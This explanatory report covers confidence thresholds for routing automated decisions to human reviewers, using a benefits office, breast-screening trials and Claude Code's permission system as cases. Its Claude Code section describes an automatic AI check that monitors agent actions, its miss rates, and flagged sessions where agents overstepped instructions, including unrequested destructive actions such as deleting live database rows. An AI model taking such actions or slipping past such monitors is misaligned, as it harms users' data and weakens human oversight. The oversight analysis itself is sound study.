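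The system had a second safeguard, which sent an image to a person if the probabilities of the two most likely answers were less than 0.10 apart. It caught nothing that the 0.90 threshold had not already caught. Probabilities sum to 1, so if the top two are that close, the higher one must be below 0.55, well under the threshold. Designers of such systems should check whether each rule can catch cases that the others miss.

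A threshold of 0.60 would have sent only 14 images to human review and still caught both errors. But choosing it on that basis relies on hindsight, because it uses the test answers. It would also be risky in a factory with poor cameras, because the classifier's accuracy fell to 38.5% when the researchers blurred the images, changed their brightness and added noise at medium strength. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya describe their threshold as conservative and recommend calibrating the scores before using the system in production.

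The usual repair adjusts the model's scores without changing the model. One method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. With two possible answers, this means dividing the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by *T*. For example, a score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by a *T* of 1.34 gives 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. An office finds *T* by trying values on cases with known answers, ideally ones the model did not learn from, and keeping the value that makes those answers most probable. A *T* above 1 corrects overconfidence, and a *T* below 1 corrects underconfidence like the steel classifier's.

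Other methods allow more complicated corrections. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. Isotonic regression can correct almost any pattern of miscalibration, but it needs more data, because with a few hundred cases it may fit noise in the sample.

When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling never changes the order of the claims. In the example above, a raw score of 0.981 becomes 0.95, so the office could get the same result by keeping the raw scores and moving its threshold to 0.981. *READY or Not* makes the general point that a threshold only needs scores that put the cases in a useful order. Calibration becomes necessary when the score is used as a probability, as in the cost rule.

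Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration within a group. If self-employed people file a tenth of the claims scored 0.95, and the system is right on 86% of those and 96% of the rest, it is right on 95% overall. The office would pass its calibration check and still make nearly three times as many errors on the self-employed claims as their scores imply. It would have to check the group separately, with enough cases to detect the difference. Even with 400 claims, it could estimate an accuracy near 95% only to within about two percentage points either way. Any repair can also fail if new claims stop resembling the old ones.

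### Two thresholds and a limited staff

When there are two possible answers, Chow's rule also fixes the lower and upper thresholds, and the doubtful cases fall in the band between them. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes the cost of a rejection as *c*, a fraction of the cost of an error, and places the thresholds at *c* and 1 − *c*. With perfect reviewers, the office's *c* would be 10/500, or 0.02, and people would see every claim with a probability of validity between 0.02 and 0.98. According to the paper, the exact probability is irrelevant outside the band. If *c* is 0.2, a case at 0.88 and a case at 0.96 get the same answer, so the system only needs to place cases on the correct side of each threshold.

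The band does not have to be symmetrical. Suppose that wrongly paying a claim costs €500 and wrongly refusing one costs €2,000, because the tenant may fall behind on the rent. Again with perfect reviewers, the system should pay without review only when the probability that the claim is valid is above 1 − 10/500 = 0.98, and refuse without review only when it is below 10/2,000 = 0.005. A claim with a 1% chance of being valid would therefore go to a caseworker, while one with a 1% chance of being invalid would be paid automatically.

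These thresholds assume that the office has enough staff time for every worthwhile review, which it won't if half the caseworkers are ill. Muric and Minton start from a review budget and search for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within it. Assuming that reviewers are perfect and both kinds of error are equally bad, they show that reviewing a case prevents an expected min(*p*, 1 − *p*) errors, where *p* is the probability of yes. This is highest at 0.5, so staff should take the claims closest to 0.5 first and work outwards until they run out of time.

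For the benefits office, this means reviewing the claims with the lowest confidence. If caseworkers could review only 2,200 claims a day, the threshold would fall to 0.90. A claim just above it would cost €50 in expected errors if the system decided and €25 if a caseworker did, so one more review a day would save about €25. A manager can use that figure to judge what extra staff are worth. Today's capacity is 3,300 reviews a day, which leaves 300 to spare. These are better used for the audit sample than for raising the threshold slightly, which would give caseworkers claims that cost less when the system decides them.

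Other methods account for the limit when setting the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Pietraszek that minimises cost while keeping the share of cases it leaves unclassified below a set value. The paper then adds a separate limit for each class. An office might want separate limits if it found that most claims on its waiting list were valid, since honest claimants would then bear most of the delay.

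The best band also depends on the measure of success. For accuracy, it is centred on 0.5. For the F1 score, which ignores correctly rejected cases, the best single cut-off is half the highest F1 the system can reach, so it is never above 0.5. A team that tunes its thresholds for F1 and then reports accuracy may have sent the wrong cases to human reviewers.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases under three distributions of scores to see how much a given number of human reviews improves accuracy. They tried 30 values for each threshold and repeated every combination 100 times. When half the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1, the best F1 achievable by reviewing 20% of the cases was about 0.93. Further reviews brought smaller and smaller gains. A few reviews removed most false matches, but finding missed matches took many more.

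Their own record-matching software did much better than any of the simulations, and they attribute this to its extremely confident scores. But an overconfident system would get an equally good result, because the calculation derives the expected errors from the scores. The method is useful for planning how many reviewers to hire, but an office needs cases with known answers to estimate how many errors it will make.

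### Choosing on some cases and testing on others

An office that has cases with known answers can try every threshold instead of using the cost formula. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics did this for software that assigns codes to descriptions of workplace injuries, such as "slipped on wet floor and fell". Alexander Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes the procedure. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases to establish the right codes. For each threshold from 0 to 100%, the bureau used the software's code when its confidence was above the threshold and the human code otherwise. It then compared the resulting codes with the experts' and looked for the threshold that gave the best overall quality.

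This procedure measures *q* instead of assuming it. The bureau's ordinary human process, which included regional and national reviewers, matched the experts on 68.3% of occupation codes and 52.2% of codes for the type of event. The software did better, matching them on 74.3% and 61.7%. People could still improve the result if they were more accurate than the software on the cases where it was unsure, so the bureau tested mixtures of human and software coding.

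The experts' answers were also open to dispute. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, reports that when regional experts coded 1,000 cases independently, pairs of them agreed on only 70.4% of codes on average. Some descriptions have no single right answer. "Firefighter/paramedic", for instance, fits two occupation codes. An office's measured error rate includes such disagreements, which no threshold will remove.

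If many thresholds are tried on the same cases, one will look best partly by luck, and its error rate on new cases will usually be higher. The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of cases, then measure its performance on another set without changing it. The second measurement also needs a confidence bound, since a small test can give a good result by chance.

Suppose the benefits office wants to show that its automated error rate is below 1.5%. It tests 1,000 fresh claims that score above the threshold and finds 10 errors, or 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.7%, so the test doesn't show that the rate is below 1.5%. With 30 errors in 3,000 claims, the rate is still 1%, but the bound falls to about 1.4%, which is low enough. Even with no errors, the office would have to check 299 claims to show that the rate is below 1%. The steel classifier got all 33 of its automatic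 decisions right, but the 95% interval for its accuracy still extended down to 89.4%.

*READY or Not* applies this procedure to the clinical audit. Its researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases and split the cases at random into two halves. On one half they chose, for each system, the threshold that needed the least human review to reach a target. On the other half they tested whether the lower confidence bound still met the target. The target applied to people and machine together, and combined reliability is

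*R* = *c* · *a* + (1 − *c*) · *h*

where *c* is the automation rate, *a* the machine's accuracy on the cases it decides and *h* the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. The benefits office's figures give 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.97 = 0.984, or 160 errors a day.

At a target of 76%, Sonnet 5 passed with 29.6% of the cases going to people, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, about a third more, despite nearly equal accuracy. GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least human review, at 10.9%, with a measured reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was only 72.5%. The researchers had tried to prevent such failures by choosing thresholds that exceeded the target by five points on the first half of the cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin passed the test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

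A 76% target is low for a benefits office. Judging by Sonnet 5's figures, about 16% of the verdicts it issued without review were wrong. The comparison between systems is more useful than any one system's figures.

The comparison also depends on an assumption. Nobody reviewed the deferred cases, so the researchers assumed that clinicians would resolve 90% of them correctly, and then repeated the analysis with other values. The share of cases that each system had to send to people at the 76% target changed a great deal:

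| System | Reviewers right 80% of the time | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.6% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 27.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 100% | 33.9% | 33.9% |

If reviewers were assumed to be 80% accurate, nine of the 16 systems could meet the target only by sending every case to a person; at 90%, only one system had to. The machines' accuracy on accepted cases never reached 90%, so with 90% accurate reviewers, no threshold could raise the combined reliability above the reviewers' own.

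The study therefore reports a break-even value for each system, which is the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the system's chosen threshold would still pass. The value is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, well below the assumed accuracy. It is 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, whose threshold would fail if reviewers were only slightly less accurate than assumed. An office that has not yet measured its caseworkers' accuracy could use the break-even value as a minimum that they must later show they can meet.

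*READY or Not* adds two conditions. If someone adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results, the office needs to test the new threshold on new cases. Related cases also count for less than independent ones. Twelve monthly claims from one household may all contain the same misread tenancy agreement, so the office should treat the household as one unit when it computes the bound.

### What conformal methods guarantee

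Conformal prediction gives an error guarantee without assuming that the model's scores are accurate probabilities. It produces a set of plausible answers for each case and limits how often the set misses the right one.

The office would start with, say, 1,000 past claims whose correct answers it knows, and calculate how strange each correct answer was under the model, for example as 1 minus the model's score for that answer. When a new claim arrives, the method does the same calculation for each possible answer. If "pay" is about as strange as the correct answers to many past claims, it stays in the set. If "refuse" is stranger than 99.6% of them, it drops out at an error level of 2%. The set then contains only "pay", and the system can act. A caseworker decides if both answers remain, which means the claim is ambiguous, or if neither does, which means the claim is unlike the earlier ones.

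In its strongest form, the method guarantees that the set misses the right answer with a probability of exactly ε, the chosen error level. It is easy to read this as a guarantee about automatic decisions, but it covers all the sets, including those that go to people. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate for sets with a single answer:

σ = (ε − *P*(empty)) / *P*(single)

A set misses when it leaves out the correct answer, so a set with both answers never misses and an empty set always does. If ε is 2%, the office should expect 200 misses in 10,000 claims. Suppose 3,000 sets contain both answers and none is empty. All 200 misses then fall on the 7,000 claims that the system decides alone, and the automated error rate is 2.9%. If 50 of those 7,000 sets were empty instead, they would account for 50 of the misses, and the automated error rate would be about 2.2%. A manager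 who had promised a 2% error rate would be wrong in both cases. Lowering ε helps, but it also puts more answers in the sets and leaves fewer claims for the system to decide alone.

Estimating the formula requires only ε and a count of each kind of set, not the right answers to the new claims. However, the formula holds exactly only in a version of the method that is given the right answer after every case. The practical version calibrates once on a fixed group of cases, and its guarantee is looser when that group is small. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, earlier papers overlooked this adjustment.

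A guaranteed error rate doesn't make a weak model useful. In one experiment on whether chemicals biodegrade, a simple model produced single answers for at most about 40% of cases at any error level, so people would have had to decide the rest.

The guarantee also assumes that new claims and calibration claims are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. A lower income limit in January breaks this assumption, because the correct answer for some of December's claims would be different under the new limit. The guarantee applies to the average error rate across all claims, so the rate for one group may be higher. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction calibrates each category separately, so the office could set an error level for self-employed claimants if it had enough of their past claims.

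### Learning which cases people decide better

The cost rule used one value of *q* for every claim, but caseworkers are better at some claims than others. Suppose they are right 99% of the time about shared tenancies and 80% of the time about foreign payslips. With the same costs as before, the threshold is 0.97 for the first type and 0.78 for the second. A claim scored 0.90 should go to a caseworker if it involves a shared tenancy and be decided by the machine if it involves a foreign payslip. A single threshold of 0.95 would send both to caseworkers.

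In learning to defer, the system makes this comparison for every case, estimating its own chance of being right and each available person's. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal rule, in which the machine decides if its best answer is at least as likely to be right as the best expert, and otherwise that expert decides. This is the cost rule with the review cost set to zero and a separate *q* for each person and case.

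Most methods for training such a system make the possible answers and the possible experts compete in one shared set of scores, which Montreuil and colleagues show can distort learning. Under one method, when several experts are right about the same case, training raises only the highest-scoring expert's score and lowers the others, so the system may never learn to use a specialist in a rare kind of case. Their alternative method estimates each expert's accuracy separately. On a standard set of clothing images, it beat a common earlier method in all 36 matched comparisons.

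The main obstacle for an office is probably data, because the system needs records of how each caseworker decided many past claims, together with the right answers, and has to be retrained when staff change. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) offers a less demanding method based on conformal sets. The machine decides a case if its set contains one answer, but if the set contains several, the case goes to the person with the best record of telling those answers apart. A caseworker with a mediocre overall record could still receive all the claims that depend on whether two tenants are a couple.

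In tests on images of skin lesions, this method used 840 labelled examples per expert, while the learning-to-defer systems used 8,000. It was more accurate than all of them with two of the three image models tested. The nine experts were simulated, with accuracies between 14% and 80%, so the test shows that the method can exploit differences between people but doesn't measure how large those differences are in a real office. Bary and colleagues found that, on everyday photographs labelled by real people, learning to defer became the better choice once each expert had provided enough labels.

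## Withdrawing human review in stages

The benefits office's threshold of 0.95 worked well on past claims. The office still has good reasons to phase the system in over months, even though the system could decide 7,000 claims on its first day.

Serious errors are rare in a good system, so a short trial may not contain any. If one decision in 1,000 wrongly stops a tenant's rent support, there is a 74% chance that a trial of 300 decisions will include no such error.

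The first cases may also be easier than later ones. An office will probably start with simple claims, such as those from tenants with one employer and one payslip a month. A clean record on these is little evidence of how the system will handle claims from self-employed tenants or families who share a flat. A trial from May to July would also miss the students who apply in September.

A limited release reduces the harm if the office has misjudged the system. Suppose the system's error rate is 5% instead of the expected 1%. With 7,000 automatic decisions a day, 350 would be wrong, but with 700 a day, only 35 would be. The office would detect the problem equally fast either way, because its caseworkers have time to check only 300 decisions a day.

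### The rule of three

If the error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the office needs enough cases that an error-free run would have only a 5% chance at that rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

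*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, if caseworkers check 300 cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, or ten working days at 300 checks a day. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 cases and 100 working days.

Each error raises the number of cases needed. With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the office needs roughly 475 cases to show an error rate below 1%. With two errors, it needs about 630.

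A good system can fail a test that allows no errors. If the true error rate is 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, 78% of samples of 300 will still contain at least one error. An office that planned for exactly 300 checks would probably see the system fail, and might be tempted to draw new samples until one had no errors, which would invalidate the 95% confidence. It's better to fix a larger sample in advance and allow for a few errors.

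The rule also assumes that the cases are a random sample of those the system will handle, that the software stays the same, and that whoever checks a case would notice an error.

### From shadow running to audit samples

At first, the system can run in the background while caseworkers decide every claim as before, without seeing its answers. The office stores both sets of answers. Engineers call this shadow running. It puts no claimant at risk and gives the office an independent human answer for every claim. However, deciding 10,000 claims a day properly would take about three times the present number of caseworkers, so the office has to do shadow running before it reduces its staff, or limit it to a share of the claims.

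Before the office moves to the next stage, the upper confidence bound on the system's error rate should be below the office's target, both overall and for groups that it has reason to worry about. The current stage should also have covered a busy season. The office can't count every disagreement with a caseworker as the system's mistake, because the caseworker may be wrong. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared AI software with radiologists on 249,402 breast screenings that the radiologists had already read in southern Denmark, and used two years of follow-up to identify cancers that the screening had missed. The researchers set the software to find the same share of all cancers as the first radiologist to read each scan. Of the cancers that screening had found, the software flagged 1,166 and the first readers 1,252.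 Of the cancers found only later, the software flagged 126 and the first readers 39. The totals were almost identical, at 1,292 and 1,291, but a comparison with the screening results alone would have made the software look worse. A benefits office has no such follow-up, so a senior caseworker should examine the disagreements.

Once the office trusts the shadow results, the system can suggest an answer for every claim while a caseworker approves or changes it. People can still stop an error before it takes effect, and the office finds out whether the suggestions make sense to the staff who have to use them. However, it loses the independent answers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. If *b* is the chance that the machine makes an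 error on a given case and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it, the share of cases in which an error gets through is

E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

E is the average over all cases. The covariance term is positive when the reviewer tends to miss errors on the same cases where the system makes them. Suppose caseworkers miss 10% of errors in general. If their misses were independent of the system's errors, 67 of the 670 errors in a full day's suggestions would get through. If the suggestions sway them and they miss 30% of the system's errors, 201 will get through. Ghanem calls the ratio of the second number to the first, here 3, the coincident-failure ratio.

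A high approval rate is poor evidence that human approval can be removed. The office should hide the suggestion on a few hundred randomly chosen claims a day, or have caseworkers enter their own answer before they see the suggestion. It should then check that the error rate still matches the shadow results.

Next, the system starts deciding claims alone and caseworkers handle only the deferred ones. The office can start with a high threshold and then lower it. The error rate is 0.5% above 0.98, but 3.5% among the 1,200 claims added by lowering the threshold to 0.95. The office can't judge the system's accuracy on these claims from its record above 0.98, so it needs evidence from the band between 0.95 and 0.98. It can collect that evidence for as long as caseworkers decide those claims without relying on the system's suggestion.

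In the final stage, the system decides every claim and people check only an audit sample. The benefits office should not go this far, because its daily errors would rise from 160 to 670. Under the cost rule, the office could stop deferring claims to people only if the system had at least a 95% chance of deciding even the lowest-scoring claims correctly. The office would have to measure accuracy on those claims separately, because average accuracy could be high even if accuracy on them was low.

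### Errors that nobody records

During shadow running, an error leaves a trace because the system's answer differs from the caseworker's. Once the system decides alone, there is only one answer to record. The number of independent answers about high-scoring claims changes as follows:

| Arrangement | Claims a person sees per day | Independent answers on claims scored 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 10,000 | 7,000 |
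| Approving every suggestion | 10,000 | None, unless staff answer first |
| Deciding deferred claims only | 3,000 | None |
| Deferred claims and an audit sample of 300 | 3,300 | 300 |
| Audit sample of 300 only | 300 | About 210 |

Without an audit sample, an office that reports no known errors for the month could be making 70 errors a day or 700. The office also can't recalibrate the high scores, because all its new answers come from claims that scored below 0.95. If it retrains the software on the software's own past decisions, the software will learn any uncorrected mistakes as right answers. Caseworkers who see only doubtful claims may also lose practice with ordinary ones.

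A random audit sample restores the missing answers. If caseworkers check 300 of the 7,000 automatic decisions, each error they find represents about 23 in the full set, so three errors in the sample suggest 70 overall. The estimate from any one day is rough, but it improves as more days are included. The office can also use these answers to recheck its calibration and set an alarm for when the error rate rises.

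The people who check the sample also make mistakes, which can distort the measured error rate when the system's errors are rare. Suppose the system decides 1% of claims wrongly and caseworkers misjudge 3%. In a sample of 300 claims, the caseworkers would find nearly all of the three real errors but would also dispute about nine correct decisions. An office that counted all 12 disagreements as errors would report a rate of 4% instead of 1%. A second person should therefore review every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the system.

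A random sample contains few cases from small groups. If self-employed tenants account for 350 of the 7,000 automatic decisions, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. The office could instead pick 100 from this group and 200 from the other 6,650. To estimate the total number of errors, it would then have to count each error found among the self-employed tenants as 3.5 errors and each error found among the other tenants as about 33, or the smaller group would have too much influence on the estimate.

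Audit samples are easy to cut when the office is busy, because no claimant is waiting for the result. But the system may also make more mistakes during an unusual rush of claims, so the office should reserve time for audits in advance.

### Breast screening with one reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI software could select the scans that needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

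The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. If the software failed to produce a score, the scan received the standard double reading. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial tested removing a second reader, not removing human review altogether.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues worried that a single reader might miss cancers, so they set a safety limit before starting the trial reported in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They could halt the trial if detection with AI support was as low as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in ordinary screening. They calculated that they would need 80,000 women to rule this out reliably. Until then, they monitored how many women radiologists called back for further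 tests, because a drop could have been an early sign of missed cancers. At 80,000 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, so the trial continued.

Two papers report the full results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) covers interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

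| Measure | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

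Screening with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings and about the same false-positive rate. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met this goal, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer.

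The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. That is little evidence from screening more than 100,000 women, and the result came out three years after the last woman joined. Few organisations can wait that long. But screening has an advantage over most automated decisions, because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, whether or not a second radiologist read the scan.

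The trial changed two things at once, which makes its results harder to apply elsewhere. Most scans lost their second reader, but the remaining reader could see the risk score and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious areas. The better detection may come from this extra information, so the results don't establish that the second reader was unnecessary all along. The researchers intended the scores to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk scans and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. To preserve some independence, they had the software hide its marks until a radiologist had finished a first look. The radiologists also used their own judgment. They had instructions to call back the women with the riskiest 1% or so of scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 38.9% of them.

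In MASAI's interim results, 30,464 of the 39,996 women screened with AI support had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them, or about one for every 5,000 scans. The trial did not test clearing those scans without a human reader, but doing so would save about three quarters of the first readings. It would also miss those six of the 244 cancers found, unless they were detected some other way. It is not known how many cancers the single readers had already missed. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on the software over time.

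Experience may also have helped. AI-supported screening had found 20% more cancers at the interim check and 29% more in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have been getting used to the software. The readers were mostly very experienced, and they worked in one centre with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares a newer version of that system with one close to the trial's. The newer version gave 93.5% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, and the older one gave that score to 87.1%. Although the newer version seems better, a programme that installs it can't assume the trial's results still hold exactly. The MASAI researchers are storing the mammograms so that they can rerun them with updated software.

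Other trials have removed human readings in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection stayed about the same. The review combines the results of three such studies but advises against using the combined figure because the studies addressed different questions. A much larger trial began in England in November 2026. It should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

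### Claude Code and the habit of approving

In Sweden, researchers removed the second reader under a written protocol, with a limit at which they could stop. Human review can also fade without anyone deciding to remove it. People get used to approving, look less carefully and eventually turn off the approval prompts, while officially they still check everything.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before changing a file or running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse when they can judge what they are approving.

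Many users had also widened the agent's permissions themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed programming languages such as Python to run freely, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

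Prompts that are hard to understand probably make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt may show only the name of a script, so the user can't tell what the script will do to their files.

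People who approve fewer actions may still pay just as much attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. Some had apparently switched from approving each action to watching the agent work.

### Replacing the prompts with an automatic check

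In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, skip this check. The model checks most other actions and ignores any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in early tests, a fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second check of the blocked actions cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test included only 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

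To compare the automatic check with people, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused.

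These figures also show that an inattentive reviewer adds little. The check alone missed 116 commands, and 110 of them would still have got through if they had also needed the tester's approval.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed about the same. This fits the idea that approving becomes a habit, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with.

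The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have damaged their own projects. Each was tested on one obviously dangerous command, which may be easier for a machine to recognise than the borderline cases in real work. The results also describe people clicking through a stream of prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

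Still, the result undermines any scheme that treats approvals as proof of good performance. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that asks for approval less often as its user approves more. In the evaluation, after a simulated user approved 95% of 20 decisions, the agent skipped a planning check on low-risk work, though it still stopped for security-sensitive files and other serious risks. Even if a reviewer carefully checked 20 decisions and found no errors, that would show only that the error rate is below about 14%. Reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's experiment might approve a run of decisions only because they had stopped reading them.

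Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database or worse, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

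This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and some return to manual review for risky work. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will involve more dangerous tasks, which could explain part of the gap. The percentages also don't show how common harm is in ordinary use, because all of these sessions had already been flagged.

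Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages, starting with a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large organisations still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Users can choose another mode, and the company still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

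Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, the program stops. Harmless work should rarely trigger this, since at a false-block rate of 0.4%, 20 accidental blocks would take about 5,000 actions. However, the rule counts only blocked actions, so a series of dangerous actions that the check wrongly allows would never bring back human review. When review does resume, the reviewer may be as used to approving actions as the testers were.

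The planned withdrawal in Claude Code therefore has the same gap as the benefits office's. Nobody reviews the actions that the check allows, and flagged sessions can't fill the gap because they aren't a random sample. To estimate how many harmful actions get through, Anthropic would need careful reviewers to examine a random sample of allowed actions from users who have agreed to share their data.

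## What happens to confidence scores when inputs change

An office chooses its threshold by studying past claims. The software then scores each new claim from its file alone, using a formula that stays the same until someone retrains the system. If the claims or the rules change, the same threshold can let through many more errors or hold up many more claims.

### Silent and visible failure

In a silent failure, scores stay high while accuracy falls. The benefits office's system still decides 7,000 claims a day and defers 3,000, but its automated error rate has risen from 1% to 4%, so it makes 280 wrong decisions a day instead of 70. The caseworkers' workload, the automation rate and the average score are unchanged. At €500 an error, the extra 210 errors cost €105,000 a day, almost as much as the whole arrangement cost before.

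In a visible failure, confidence scores fall. More claims score below 0.95, and deferrals rise from 3,000 to 4,500 a day. The decisions the system still makes may be as accurate as before, but caseworkers can handle only 3,300 claims a day, so 1,200 are left over every evening.

| | Ordinary day | Silent failure | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the system decides alone | 7,000 | 7,000 | 5,500 |
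| Automated error rate | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Automated errors | 70 | 280 | 55 |
| Claims deferred | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Deferred claims left undecided | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

The office will notice the visible failure within a day or two because the queue will grow. The danger is that it will then lower the threshold to shorten the queue. If the low scores were justified, this would make the failure silent by letting unreliable decisions through without review.

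### Which changes cause which failure

Concept shift occurs when the correct answer for the same file changes. If the mix of files stays the same, so do the confidence scores, and the system still decides 70% of claims. Suppose a new rule on savings means that the system gets 210 more payments wrong each day, raising daily errors from 70 to 280. No method that uses only files and scores can detect this. The office has to learn about the change from the law or from people who check the answers.

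Label shift, a change in the share of each outcome, can also leave scores untouched, but it affects payments and refusals differently. In the earlier example, a recession raised the share of valid claims from 60% to 75%. This doubled the odds that a claim is valid from 1.5 to 3, so the odds for any particular file doubled too. When the system refuses a claim with a confidence of 0.95, the chance that the claim is valid is now 9.5%, up from 5%. When it pays a claim with the same confidence, the chance that the claim is invalid is now 2.6%, down from 5%. Because these changes offset each other, the total error rate may barely move.

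Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SHIFT-JEV* that such a change has little effect on confidence. They tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of answers, and in one test they made some news topics up to 100 times as common as others. Methods that tracked the models' confidence, or how unusual each article looked, detected the change in at most 1% of simulated runs. Accuracy didn't fall in this test, but the benefits example shows that it could fall for one kind of decision.

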